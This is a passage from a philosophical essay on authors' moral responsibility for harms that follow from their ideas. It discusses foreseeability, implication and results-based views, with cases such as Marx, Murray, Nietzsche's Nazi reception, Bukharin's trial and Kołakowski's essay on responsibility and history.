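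The positive principle means that the view can also favour publishing. In another case, Petra is only 10% confident that rich people have a duty to buy mosquito nets for the poor, but she knows that her paper will lead Susan to give about $50, enough to protect 50 people from malaria. York thinks Petra should publish because the possible good is so large. By the same reasoning, Marx had a strong case for publishing what he knew about child labour. If Murray had good grounds for thinking that welfare was trapping poor families, he had a strong case for saying so in *Losing Ground*.

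York mentions Marx only in a footnote, where he writes that Marxists who condemn the Soviet Union must say one of three things. They can say that Marx was right but should not have published, that other foreseeable outcomes were good enough to justify the risk, or that he should have published his economic theories in a different way. But York's principles cover only foreseeable harm, so Marxists could also say that no reasonable person in Marx's place could have expected anything like the Soviet Union. Whether that is plausible depends partly on whether anyone warned him.

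### Arvan's five legal notions

Douglas and York mainly advise people who have not yet published. Marcus Arvan (2023), in *(When) Are Authors Culpable for Causing Harm?*, also considers how to judge those who have. He argues that we can adapt five legal notions to decide whether a work caused harm, how culpable its author is, how authors can protect themselves from blame, and how to develop new rules for publishing.

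*Liability* means being answerable for a harm. In court, it usually leads to damages or a sentence. For an author, the nearest equivalents are probably criticism, an apology or a correction.

In court, the *burden of proof* normally falls on the accuser. If the same is true of authors, people who blame Marx for famines or Murray for people losing aid have to show the connection between the ideas and the harm.

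*Legal causation* has two parts. Mendenhall (2014) explains that a prosecutor has to show that the defendant's act was a "but for" cause of the harm, which is the counterfactual test again, and also that it was the "proximate" or legal cause. The second test is needed because the first covers too many acts. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, gives the example of a minor car crash that leads to the victim getting poor medical care. The crash is a "but for" cause of the poor care and of any loss to the victim's wife, and the chain could go on indefinitely. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain uses the word "fortuity" for this problem, because sometimes only the barest chance connects the act to the harm. If the Bolsheviks took power only because of a world war and several strokes of luck, *Capital* could be a "but for" cause of Soviet rule without being a legal cause of it.

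*Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that makes a harmful act a crime. Applied to authors, the term covers the same states of mind the chemist could have, from intention to negligence.

*Reasoning by precedent* means deciding new cases in line with similar old ones. It is especially useful for comparing Marx and Murray, because anyone who condemns one of them for ignoring an obvious danger must apply the same rule to the other.

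Arvan asks whether authors can be culpable even when other people misuse their ideas, either because they failed to guard against harmful misreadings or because they took precautions but could reasonably expect people to do harm with the ideas anyway. He thinks authors can take steps that make them immune from blame, though he allows that complete answers depend on controversial views about free speech. York's formula helps explain why precautions might not be enough. The chemist's warning about water makes a poisoning less likely, but if the magazine has many readers with grudges, the probability may still be above the threshold.

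The law is not always a good guide to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats as an open question how far causation in the law differs from causation in everyday life, and what would justify the difference. Courts have practical reasons to cut off long chains of liability, so an author whom a court would clear might still deserve some blame, just as Blomberg thinks Stringer deserves some for telling Omar the truth. Courts also hear both sides under agreed rules of evidence, while most people who condemn Marx or Murray have heard mainly one side.

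### Effects nobody could predict

One objection to the foreseeability view is that books can have effects decades later that nobody could have guessed. For example, a harmful argument might improve the lives of its victims' grandchildren, or a kind one might lead to a massacre. York replies that we should save a drowning child even though the child might grow up to be a serial killer, because we have no more reason to expect that than to expect something equally good. Such possibilities cancel out, leaving the effects we do have reason to expect.

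The answer works, but it means that, on this view, Marx isn't responsible for any harm he had no reason to expect, however terrible. Whether he had reason to expect a harm depends largely on how we describe it. Nobody in 1867 could have foreseen the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, but someone might have foreseen that a party ruling without opposition would abuse its power. Douglas's farmer is at fault for the fire even without knowing whose barn would burn, so it seems fair to ask only whether an author could have expected that kind of harm. But if the kind is as broad as "people may suffer in a revolution", almost every radical writer in history is guilty. A fair test needs a description narrow enough that some authors would pass it.

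### Whether caution favours received opinion

A more worrying objection is that people's estimates of risk depend on what they already believe. In 1792, when Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, many respectable people thought that equality for women would wreck family life. York considers whether his principles would have told her not to publish. He says no, because any harm to society was tiny compared with the harm women were already suffering. That is true, but much easier to see now. The people of the time who most needed to be persuaded would have estimated those harms very differently.

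York has a better reply in the positive principle. Even someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that women were suffering a great injustice would have had a strong reason to publish the argument, since so much was at stake. York notes that Jeremy Bentham hid his writings against the persecution of homosexuals for fear that they would damage the reputation of his other work. A cautious Bentham might have felt justified under the negative principle alone, but under the positive principle he probably should have published. Received opinion still affects the estimates on both sides, so the objection remains, but York's view can favour publishing as well as silence.

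The philosopher Graham Priest objects to any limits on philosophy because he thinks philosophers are free to challenge everything. In *Risky Inquiry*, Rima Basu replies that philosophy has always had limits. For example, a student who answers every argument by doubting that the outside world exists is doing philosophy badly. Basu also cites Kristie Dotson, a philosopher who often has to explain why her questions count as philosophy. Basu argues that if philosophers already limit what they discuss, they could set those limits with more thought for the people affected. But she thinks many existing limits are unfair to people like Dotson, which is a reason to be wary of whoever sets the new ones.

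Basu's other suggestion, which is easier to accept, is to apply the idea of inductive risk to philosophy. Researchers need far more evidence that a new drug is safe than that a stamp-making machine works, and she thinks philosophers should likewise meet a higher standard when they write about the standing of vulnerable groups. Authors could still take on dangerous subjects, but they would have to meet that higher standard, whether they write about race and intelligence or recommend the violent overthrow of governments.

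### Giving bad readers a veto

If authors are responsible for whatever harm they can foresee, it may seem that anyone can stop a book by threatening to react badly to it. York rules this out when the bad reaction is very unlikely. In one of his cases, Petra publishes a sound argument for eating animals, and Susan misunderstands it and concludes that she may eat people too. Susan's mistake is so unlikely that nobody would say Petra should not have published. But threats can make violence very likely. In 1989 Iran's supreme leader called for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie over *The Satanic Verses*, and in August 2022 a man stabbed Rushdie on a stage in New York State.

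A 2022 essay from the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, uses an imaginary case. A man takes a step that he knows will cause a gunman to carry out a threat to kill a woman. He surely bears some responsibility for her death, although he did not encourage the gunman. The essay argues that we are sometimes partly responsible for other people's violence even when we do not welcome it. If so, Rushdie's defenders can't rely only on the fact that someone else committed the violence.

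They can say he had good reason to publish. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and a writer who gives in to threats teaches people that threats work. The man in the imaginary case had no comparable reason for what he did. I think this is the right defence of Rushdie, and it means we can't use foreseeability to assign blame without also judging the author's reasons.

The defence helps Marx and Murray less. Rushdie's attackers hated his book, while the people whose actions count against Marx and Murray mostly admired theirs. Refusing to be bullied is a good reason to ignore an enemy's threats, but not to ignore what one's supporters are likely to do. Some risk of a veto remains, because racists' delight at a true finding would count against publishing it. On York's approach, their delight counts only as far as it would lead to serious harm, and an author can weigh the benefits of publishing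 against that harm.

### What the ideas are worth

York may not count all of those benefits. In his table, the only good that can come of Petra's article is Susan's enjoyment of meat. But if the article is right, its readers also learn something about ethics. If that were worth even half as much as Susan's enjoyment, publishing would score 0.35 instead of −0.1, and Petra should go ahead. Douglas avoids the problem because she counts knowledge as a good in itself and weighs it against human rights, quality of life and the environment.

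York is less sure that truth should be counted separately. He doubts that society has always gained from discovering truths, since some led to better weapons, and he doubts that philosophers discover many truths anyway. He thinks that if past philosophers had followed his principles, the world would have lost mainly works like Kant's defence of slavery. He admits that showing this would take hundreds of pages of historical research, so for now the claim is largely a hopeful guess.

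The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes suggests that a harmful argument can also help by putting into words a prejudice people already hold, which gives others a chance to fight it. York is sceptical. He cites the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who found that scientific evidence for equality has done little to reduce prejudice. If Kitcher is right, later corrections do not undo the harm of a mistaken claim about race, which counts heavily against publishing one on weak evidence.

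York concedes one point that helps Murray's case. If scholars hold back arguments because they might do harm, the public may suspect that the harmful conclusions are true. York thinks this matters little in philosophy, where readers can work out the missing arguments themselves, but he accepts the worry in the sciences, where people depend on researchers to report the evidence. Murray's claims about test scores and Marx's about wages and profits both rest on such evidence, so both men had a reason to publish that philosophers often lack.

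## The view that authors answer for what their ideas imply

On the foreseeability view, an author can be to blame when a reader takes a book to mean the opposite of what it says, so long as the mistake was predictable. Many people find that unfair. If a racist quotes half a sentence from a pamphlet against racism, the pamphlet's author seems innocent, even if they could easily have guessed that somebody would do it. On the implication view, the author seems innocent because authors answer only for uses that follow from their ideas, and a distortion does not. This also explains why an author is more embarrassed by a faithful disciple who does something terrible than by a dishonest one.

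### What "follows from" means

Suppose the chemist now writes a monthly gardening column. If the column tells readers to spray their dandelions, it *recommends* spraying dandelions.

A use is *implied* if the text never mentions it but it follows from the text together with a premise the author accepted. Suppose the chemist writes in this month's column that the mixture is the right treatment for anything that ruins a lawn, having complained in last month's that moles ruin lawns. A reader who pours the mixture down a molehill has drawn a correct conclusion from the chemist's own statements, even if the chemist is fond of moles and never connected the two columns.

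A use of an idea is *imported* if it needs a premise the author rejected. For example, a chemist might publish a recipe for killing whatever ruins a lawn, and write that the mixture must never go near people. A man who uses it to poison his neighbour's well may feel that the neighbour, too, is ruining his lawn. But he also has to believe that people are fair targets, which the chemist rejected.

Let T be the claims in the text, A the other claims the author accepted, and U the instruction to do the act. The text recommends U if T contains U. It implies U if T does not contain U but T and A together entail it. The use is imported if the argument for U also needs a premise P, and A contains not-P. Without some limit on the added premises, any instruction would follow from any text, because anyone could add the premise "if this text is true, do the act". So most arguments about what follows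 from a book are about what else its author believed.

Often the author had no opinion on the missing premise. The chemist may never have thought about whether hedgehogs ruin lawns. In that case it seems reasonable to hold authors answerable only as far as their other views support the premise. How far they do is a matter of judgement, and the problem will come up often with long-dead authors.

Authors also contradict themselves. Smith quotes Stephen Crites, a historian of Hegelianism, who attributed the quarrels among Hegel's followers partly to "contradictory tendencies within Hegel's system". In standard logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so an inconsistent author's ideas would imply every use and its opposite. The sensible course is to ask which passages a reader relied on and whether the author took them back elsewhere.

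### Nietzsche and the Nazis

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a German philosopher who attacked Christianity, democracy and conventional morality, often in short, disconnected passages. He had a mental breakdown in 1889 and never recovered. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, the widow of a prominent antisemite, took control of his manuscripts and ran the Nietzsche Archive in Weimar. Hitler visited it in 1932, 1933 and 1934. According to Klassik Stiftung Weimar's *Nietzsche in National Socialism* (2024), the text of an exhibition at the archive, nobody knows whether Hitler thought seriously about Nietzsche's writings.

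Alfred Baeumler, a philosopher who later worked for the Nazi Party, did as much as anyone to make Nietzsche look like a Nazi. In 1931, soon after the copyright expired, he published two volumes of extracts from Nietzsche, *The System* and *The Crisis of Europe*. Mazzino Montinari, who edited Nietzsche's collected works, writes that Baeumler drew them mainly from *The Will to Power*. Baeumler's own book on Nietzsche came out the same year and followed the same two-part plan. Readers who used the extracts to check his interpretation were relying on quotations he had chosen.

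Förster-Nietzsche compiled *The Will to Power* from her brother's late notes and gave it its title. Time's *Her Brother's Keeper* reports that when the scholar Karl Schlechta finally got access to the papers, he found jottings that Nietzsche never intended to publish in that form. A sentence from the book shows that a thought occurred to Nietzsche, but not that he recommended it.

To use Nietzsche to justify persecuting the Jews, the Nazis had to add the antisemites' own programme, which he despised. He called in print for Germany to throw out its antisemitic ranters. In 1887 he asked the antisemitic publicist Theodor Fritsch how he thought it felt to hear antisemites speak the name of Zarathustra, the hero of Nietzsche's best-known book. Nietzsche was often hostile to the teachings of Judaism, as JTA's *Podach States Nietzsche Resented Anti-Semitism* acknowledges. Nazis could quote his hostile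 passages accurately, but those passages did not lead to race laws without the antisemites' programme. Some Nazis noticed that he was a poor fit for their cause. In 1936 Curt von Westernhagen, a dentist and keen Nazi, warned his comrades that Nietzsche had stood "in the ranks of Judaism". Westernhagen had no wish to clear Nietzsche's name, so his testimony is stronger evidence than an admirer's.

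Deriving German nationalism from Nietzsche's ideas also requires a premise he rejected. In an 1886 notebook, he wrote that anyone with values higher than the fatherland would be a hypocrite to play the patriot. This too is only a note, but it agrees with what he published.

Nietzsche's contempt for democracy is harder to excuse. He distrusted majorities and thought little of equality. The Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo held that the condemnation of revolution was the guiding thread of all Nietzsche's thought. If that is even roughly right, writers who used Nietzsche against the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, needed only to add that it was the kind of government he disliked. His ideas probably implied that use. They did not imply replacing the republic with an all-powerful state, since *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* calls the state the coldest of all cold monsters.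 So Nietzsche may be answerable for some of what the Nazis took from him and not the rest.

Many people think this judges Nietzsche too harshly, because the damage was his sister's doing. History News Network's *'Criminal' manipulation of Nietzsche by sister to make him look anti-Semitic* quotes the scholar Christian Niemeyer, who calls her forgeries "criminally scandalous" and says she wanted her brother to look as right-wing as she was. If so, her readers were acting on her ideas, not his. Robert Holub, a Nietzsche scholar, disagrees, and told The New European that she was a bad editor but not a Nazi one. Some of her cuts removed rude remarks about herself, and she left in some of his criticisms of antisemitism. Alice Malone adds that a letter of December 1887, which critics list among the falsifications, exists only in Förster-Nietzsche's version, and that her doubtful edits seem to play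 up his criticism of antisemitism. If she invented that letter, she made her brother look more opposed to antisemitism, not less.

Holub and Malone seem to be right, at least about her motives, so Nietzsche's defenders should rely on the books he published himself, before she had any control over them. Those books are enough to clear him of recommending antisemitism, but they do not show that he was a democrat.

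### Whether it was an accident

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida thought this defence of Nietzsche missed something. In "Otobiographies", a lecture printed in *The Ear of the Other* (1985), he discusses the talks on education that Nietzsche gave in Basel in 1872. Nietzsche wanted to replace academic freedom with obedience, discipline and great leaders, and his word for a leader was *Führer*. Derrida allows that it would be crude to single out that word and hear Hitler in it, and he reports that Nietzsche broke off the series and swore not to publish it. But he is unimpressed by the reply that Nietzsche never wanted Nazism and would have vomited at it.

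One of Derrida's reasons is that a text's effects don't depend only on what its author meant. Another is that even if the Nazis falsified Nietzsche, someone still has to explain how they could, because "one can't falsify just anything". Derrida adds that the Nazi regime is the only one to have used Nietzsche's name as a major official banner. He concludes that this cannot be wholly an accident and that something in the writing must have made the falsification possible. He does not claim that the Nazi reading is the best or the last one, and he is not assigning blame, although people who quote him sometimes are.

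He is right that some books are easier to falsify than others. Mill's *On Liberty* would be hard to turn into a fascist handbook. But "not wholly an accident" is a modest conclusion, and it would be true even if the text had contributed very little. One regime is also weak evidence of a pattern. The Nazis had other reasons to pick Nietzsche: he was famous and German, his copyright had run out, and his sister welcomed their interest. They claimed Goethe as well, and a 1933 radio talk named him and the Prussian soldiers as Nietzsche's two starting points. Not all Nazis were eager to claim Nietzsche, either. The Klassik Stiftung Weimar's text describes Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologue, as showing little interest in him.

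A more general reply is that people who hate each other can claim any rich text as their own. In 1932 the satirist Kurt Tucholsky joked that if you told him what you needed, he would find you a Nietzsche quotation for it, a line Robert Wistrich (2001) quotes in an essay on Nietzsche's responsibility. Mussolini wrote an essay on Nietzsche as a socialist in 1908 and later said Nietzsche had cured him of socialism. Oscar Levy, a German Jew who edited the first complete English edition, spent decades defending Nietzsche against the nationalists. Derrida accepts the point and says there can always be a Nietzscheanism of the left and of the right, and even a Marxism of the right.

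So we learn little from the fact that a movement claimed an author. But when two sides claim the same book, one may have had to add far more to it than the other. Levy could quote Nietzsche's remarks about antisemites unaltered, while Baeumler had to turn a man who loathed German nationalism into its prophet. Similarly, if the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski was right that Stalinism was one possible reading of Marx, that reading may still have needed premises Marx rejected.

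### Skinner on what a writer was doing

To judge a use of an idea, we need to know what the author was trying to do, and the English historian Quentin Skinner has spent much of his career on how to find out. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), he attacked the habit of reading later doctrines back into earlier writers. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who made some remarks about rulers carrying out laws and peoples making them. Modern scholars argued over whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the argument meaningless, because the doctrine grew out of debates that began some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have meant to contribute to them.

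Skinner developed a more positive account in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, drawing on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In one example, a policeman tells someone skating on a pond that part of the ice is thin. We can know exactly what his words mean without knowing what he was doing in saying them, which was probably warning the skater. Austin called this the illocutionary force of a remark. He used the term perlocutionary for what the policeman brings about by saying it, such as frightening or amusing the skater.

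The distinction matters most when a text seems to recommend something. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet calling for the suppression, and preferably the execution, of Protestants outside the Church of England. Defoe was himself a dissenter and was mocking people who made such demands. Read literally, the pamphlet recommends persecution. Once we know it was satire, we can see that a persecutor who took it as encouragement misused it.

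For less obvious cases, Skinner proposes comparing a statement with what other people were saying on the subject at the time, to see whether the author was repeating an accepted view, attacking it or adding to it. We can then check the result against the author's other beliefs and motives. In *Ecce Homo*, the autobiography he wrote shortly before his collapse, Nietzsche predicts "wars the like of which have never yet been seen". He might have been warning his readers, boasting, or looking forward to the wars. The same passage speaks of a war of spirits and the end of the old power structures, and he despised German jingoism, so a call for German conquest is the least likely reading, though it's still hard to read the passage as a simple warning.

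This method can show whether an author recommended something and provide good evidence of which premises they accepted, but it cannot settle what those premises imply. Skinner says that any complex text contains far more meaning than its author could have intended, and that the unintended meaning is still part of what the text means. The chemist did not intend to recommend poisoning moles, but that conclusion still follows from the chemist's premises, whatever research shows about the chemist's intentions.

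People who use Skinner to defend an author can overlook what the author's ideas imply. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato, Hegel and Marx for encouraging totalitarianism. Weinstein and Zakai (2006), in *Exile and interpretation*, object that Hegel could not have been a totalitarian, because the ideology did not exist when he published his political philosophy in 1821, and that Popper confused Hegel's influence with his intentions. That is a good answer to the charge that Hegel wanted a totalitarian state, but his arguments could still support one, since people can commit themselves to conclusions they have no word for.

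Another complaint about Popper's method is that a critic who uses it may supply the missing premises himself and then blame the author for the result. Popper was trying to build up a position "really worth attacking", and he admitted that no philosopher had ever defended it in that form. He also said that he neither could nor wished to spend unlimited time researching a philosopher he abhorred.

### Careless authors and unlucky ones

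The implication view seems too lenient on authors who are easy to misread. The philosopher Berel Lang discusses this problem in "Misinterpretation as the Author's Responsibility", an essay in Golomb and Wistrich's collection on Nietzsche and fascism. According to Compulsive Reader's *A Review of Nietzsche, Godfather of Fascism* (2005), Lang argues that Nietzsche expected misinterpretation and fought it, but was still partly responsible for it. Wistrich regards the Nazi picture of an antisemitic Nietzsche as a grave falsification, but agrees that Nietzsche's ambiguous terms and sweeping generalisations left his work open to misuse.

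Nietzsche knew that readers could misuse a writer's ideas. In 1878 he compared the worst readers to plundering soldiers who take what they can use and leave the rest dirty and in disorder. Yet he kept writing in aphorisms, which are among the easiest forms of writing to take out of context. That could be a fault, though vagueness can also serve a purpose. Defoe's satire worked because it sounded real, and the government put him in the pillory for it.

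But anyone who blames Nietzsche for this is no longer relying on the implication view, because a distortion does not follow from the text, however much the style invited it. They are accusing him of recklessness, of seeing a risk and doing too little about it. On the implication view, we can conclude that the Nazis misread him. To judge whether he should have made his work harder to misread, we have to return to what he could foresee and what he would have lost by writing more clearly.

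The view can also be too harsh, because a faithful use can cause harm that no one could have foreseen. Suppose runoff from the gardens kills the fish, which no scientist could have predicted when the column appeared. The gardeners did exactly what the chemist recommended, so the chemist cannot call it misuse, but it would still be odd to blame the chemist.

The chemist can't go on recommending the mixture as if nothing had happened. Authors whose ideas turn out to imply something terrible likewise have to give up part of those ideas or accept the implication, even if nobody has acted on it yet.

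## The view that effects matter more than intentions

People who say that good intentions are no excuse usually have actual harms in mind. Runoff from the gardens killed the fish, even though the chemist could not have predicted it, and millions died under governments that quoted Marx. These people may be judging the author's actions, the ideas, or the author's character, and a judgment about one does not settle the others.

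### Blame as a tool

Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results. Some count the results an author could have expected, as York does in his sums about Petra. Others count what actually happens. The British philosopher G. E. Moore took the second, stricter view in *Ethics* (1912). On his account, the chemist acted wrongly by publishing the column, because the fish died.

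This is less harsh than it sounds, since Moore also thought that someone who does the wrong thing may not deserve blame for it. Blaming is itself an act with results. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded that when utilitarians call a quality praiseworthy, they should mean that praising it is useful because praise will produce more of it. In 1961, J. J. C. Smart applied the same thinking to blame, using the example of a schoolboy called Tommy who has not done his homework. If Tommy is lazy, a scolding may get him to work. If he is too stupid to do the homework, scolding him is pointless.

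By this reasoning, nobody should blame the chemist for what happened to the fish, because blame cannot help people predict unforeseeable harms. Blame can lead people to take precautions, such as checking whether a mixture is poisonous, so an author's foresight and care still matter on this account, but only because blame can influence them.

One objection is that blaming the innocent might be useful. If denouncing one careful author frightened a hundred careless ones into checking their facts, consequentialists would seem to have a reason to do it. They usually reply that this would backfire, since authors would soon learn that care does not protect them. That is probably true, but it means the author's innocence matters only because blaming the innocent has bad effects. P. F. Strawson complained in 1962 that accounts of this kind treat a wrongdoer as someone to manage or train, whereas people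 who resent an injury are responding to the ill will or indifference behind it.

The account also gives strange answers about the dead. Blaming Marx cannot change what he does, so whether to blame him depends on the effects on the living. In Warsaw in 1957, blaming him might have weakened a dogma that the state enforced. In the United States a few years earlier, it might have helped get a schoolteacher fired. A consequentialist might therefore have reason to blame Marx in one place and excuse him in the other, on the same evidence. That may be good advice about what to say in each place, but it doesn't tell us whether Marx was at fault.

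### Impact over intent

People often explain the slogan "impact over intent" with the example of stepping on someone's foot. The person who did it should move and apologise before explaining that it was an accident. This is sensible advice about what to do next. Like the blameless chemist who gets a call from the hospital, a person can owe a response without having done anything blameworthy.

The American historian Ibram X. Kendi applies similar thinking to racism in *How to Be an Antiracist* (2019). He defines a racist policy as "any measure that produces or sustains racial inequity between racial groups". Under this definition, a legislator's good intentions cannot make a policy less racist. Kendi uses "racist" to describe what a person is doing or saying at a given moment, not as a permanent label, and he applies it to a speech he gave as a teenager.

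Kendi defines a racist idea, by contrast, as one that suggests that one racial group is inferior or superior to another in any way. This definition also leaves out intentions, but it depends on the idea's content rather than its effects. A racist book is still racist if nobody reads it, and a bigot who quotes half a sentence from a pamphlet against racism does not make the pamphlet racist. Whether Murray's ideas meet the definition would depend largely on whether a claim about average test scores amounts to a claim about inferiority, which readers of *The Bell Curve* dispute. Critics who call Marxism a murderous idea because of the death toll are judging it by its results, which is a harsher test than Kendi's. Anyone who judges Marx this way should judge Murray's ideas by their results as well.

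Judging by impact works best for rules and procedures. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements shut out far more black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The court reached its decision without finding that the company had meant to discriminate. The company could stop using the requirements without anyone having to decide what its managers deserved.

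A book is harder to judge by its effects, because those effects depend on what readers add to it. Judging *Capital* solely by its impact would mean giving one verdict on a work that both Swedish social democrats and the Khmer Rouge claimed to follow.

### Merleau-Ponty and the Moscow trial

In *Humanism and Terror* (1947), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty judged people by results. The book grew out of articles he wrote in 1946 and 1947, when he was close to the communists but not a member of their party. He was responding to Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940), in which Rubashov, an old Bolshevik, serves the party one last time by confessing to crimes he did not commit.

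Rubashov is partly modelled on Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who had opposed Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming. In March 1938, prosecutors in Moscow accused him of spying, sabotage and plotting murder. He pleaded guilty to the "sum total" of the crimes of an opposition bloc, whether or not he had known about them. He said he was responsible "as one of the leaders and not as a cog". But he denied spying or taking any part in the murders, and told the court that relying on the confession of the accused was a medieval principle. The state shot him two days after the trial ended.

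Merleau-Ponty thought this plea made sense. He rejected the spying charges and did not believe that Bukharin had wanted to harm the revolution. But political leaders always act on guesses about the future, he argued, and other people have to live with the consequences. A leader who guesses wrong in good faith is still responsible for what he helped bring about. In 1938 nobody could be sure what a divided party would mean for the Soviet Union. After the German invasion, Merleau-Ponty thought, people could see the opposition as a danger to the country, whatever its members had intended.

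He compared Bukharin with Frenchmen who had collaborated in 1940 because they honestly believed Germany had won. The Allied victory made their choice treason. The comparison must have been powerful for French readers who had just watched the trials of collaborators.

Police pressure is a problem for his reading, because Bukharin confessed after about three months in prison, with a young wife and a baby son to fear for. It is risky to treat a plea made in those conditions as a theory of responsibility, although his denials in court suggest that some of what he said was his own.

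A 1970 review in The New York Review of Books disputed Merleau-Ponty's history. The reviewer, who had lived under Nazi occupation, thought it far-fetched that the terror was needed to defeat Germany. Khrushchev had said in 1956 that the purges badly damaged Soviet defences. The reviewer also doubted that time makes the meaning of political acts clear. Someone who buys shares may look wrong after six months and right after a year, and historians still argue about the Crusades. If outcomes decided whether an act was right, nobody could have condemned collaborators until the war was over. Merleau-Ponty did not believe that, since he admired the Resistance for taking risks when defeat seemed probable.

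A more recent article in Spanish, *Once again about the Notion of Political Responsibility in Humanism and Terror*, challenges the idea that an act can be a betrayal whatever the person intended. This objection seems right. A general who loses a battle by accident hasn't betrayed his army. Merleau-Ponty could have said that Bukharin weakened the Soviet Union and should answer for it politically, perhaps by losing office. But calling him a traitor is a claim about his loyalty, which needs evidence about his intentions.

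Even if Merleau-Ponty is right about leaders, his view does not obviously apply to authors. Bukharin had held power and could reasonably expect people to act on his decisions. Marx led an international workers' association for some years, so he was a political actor too, but not in the states that later used his name.

The reviewer thought it unfair to attack Merleau-Ponty for ambiguities he had not intended, even though readers could use *Humanism and Terror* to argue that any choice is as good as another, or to excuse police terror. The reviewer thus gave more weight to Merleau-Ponty's intentions than Merleau-Ponty's theory gave to Bukharin's. The translator, John O'Neill, also describes Merleau-Ponty as opposed to both historical fatalism and senseless violence. According to Public Seminar's *Merleau-Ponty's Doubt* (2019), after the Korean War Merleau-Ponty described his earlier "wait-and-see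 Marxism" as a dubious dream.

### Guilt without bad intentions

Merleau-Ponty was describing an outlook that Soviet officials already had. In May 1922, while his government was preparing a criminal code, Lenin sent the commissar of justice draft wording for it. One version covered propaganda that "objectively serves" the interests of the hostile part of the international bourgeoisie. Under that wording, someone whose words helped the bourgeoisie could be guilty without intending to help it.

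Koestler's novel shows where this view can lead. The state shoots an agricultural scientist and thirty of his colleagues because he recommends nitrate fertiliser when the leader prefers potash. Rubashov writes in his diary that subjective good faith "is of no interest". On this reasoning, a scientist who sincerely recommends the wrong fertiliser is as dangerous as a saboteur, because a poor harvest could lose a war.

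Real prosecutors seldom said this so openly in court. They accused Bukharin of spying and conspiracy, crimes that require bad intentions, and invented the evidence. Perhaps they knew that the public would not accept a death sentence for a sincere mistake. But the step from "this opinion helps the enemy" to "this person is an enemy" was familiar in communist states, and it required only the party's prediction that the opinion would cause harm.

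Some of Marx's critics say his intentions are irrelevant because of what followed. Governments claiming his authority used the same standard against their own citizens. That doesn't refute the critics, because a principle can be correct even if tyrants abused it. Blaming a dead philosopher in an essay is also far less serious than shooting an agronomist, and the critics are judging deaths that have happened, while the party punished people for harm it predicted. But anyone who thinks Bukharin's good faith should have counted in his favour needs a reason why Marx's should not.

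### Kołakowski's reply

Leszek Kołakowski, who later argued that Stalinism was one possible reading of Marx, had once accepted the party's reasoning. *None of It Matters Now* (Edison, 2025) describes how the war shaped him. The Nazis executed his father, and he joined the Polish communists in 1946. He later recalled believing that communism had to be imposed by force because it was the future of humanity. His teacher Tadeusz Kroński encouraged him to see the evils of the present as part of a rational historical process.

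That belief became much harder to hold after Stalin died in 1953. A defector from the Polish security service described its torture methods on Radio Free Europe, and in 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's cult of personality. Kołakowski published "Responsibility and History" in a Warsaw weekly the following year. Edison explains that Kołakowski was criticising intellectuals, including himself, who had accepted Stalin's crimes in the name of progress.

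In the essay, Kołakowski argues that a theory of historical progress cannot replace ordinary moral standards. He allows that crimes may sometimes bring about things of real value. The values are still values, he writes, "nor do the crimes cease to be crimes". So even a correct prediction that terror would lead to a better society would not show that an interrogator did nothing wrong. Similarly, even if a doctor could prove that an epidemic would kill a certain number of people whatever anyone did, the doctor would not be permitted to poison one of them.

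Kołakowski also doubts that anybody can have such a theory. People who claim to know where history is going see it from their own time and according to their own needs, so a party that claims to speak for history is offering its own opinion. Socialists must therefore decide what is right without any guarantee of success, and he says that the true socialist "acts at the risk of losing". Olczyk (2017), in *Marxist Trait of Revisionism*, presents the essay as a way out of a choice between two attitudes, the "clerkish" one of staying out of politics to keep one's principles clean and the revolutionary one of letting history decide them.

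The essay made a great impression on young intellectuals across Eastern Europe, according to TriQuarterly (1971). In an open letter in The Socialist Register (1973), the English historian E. P. Thompson wrote that it "remains without equal". Władysław Gomułka, the head of the Polish party, attacked Kołakowski as a "revisionist" in May 1957. The party expelled him in 1966, days after he told a meeting of Warsaw students that Poland had made no progress in ten years. By then it had long worried about his influence on the young, so it too was judging a thinker by his supposed effects.

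Kołakowski's argument defeats the claim that history can acquit the hangman or convict the victim, but it does not show that good intentions excuse everything, and he did not think they did. In his reply to Thompson, quoted by the philosopher Stephen Hicks in *Kolakowski on Leftist responsibility*, he says that both of them had supported a regime of slave labour and police terror, "whatever our noble intentions" had been. He adds that their ignorance may have been a refusal to get rid of ignorance. That is a charge of negligence or worse, based on what he and Thompson could have known at the time rather than on how history turned out.

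### Two careful authors

Suppose two authors write equally careful books about land reform, and both condemn violence. One book goes out of print. A guerrilla army adopts the other, drops the passages that condemn violence, and massacres landlords. Is the second author more to blame than the first?

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in a 1976 symposium with Thomas Nagel. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him and will rightly tell him he is not to blame. Yet he will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not, which Williams calls agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he felt none.

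Nagel starts from the principle that people are to blame only for what is in their control, and shows how often our judgements break it. We blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who swerves just as badly down an empty road. Nagel also says that if the American Revolution had been a bloody failure that led to worse repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots. This example suits authors especially well, because Jefferson wrote the Declaration of Independence and its words would have been the same whether the Revolution succeeded or failed. Nagel does not think we can simply drop either the principle or the judgements that break it.

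A consequentialist who judges by actual results will say that publishing the second book was wrong and publishing the first was not. One who judges by expected results will treat the two decisions alike. Both can see that the two authors took the same care, so blaming only the second author would teach other authors nothing about how to behave. Blaming only one might still attract more attention, but that is an uncomfortable reason to do it.

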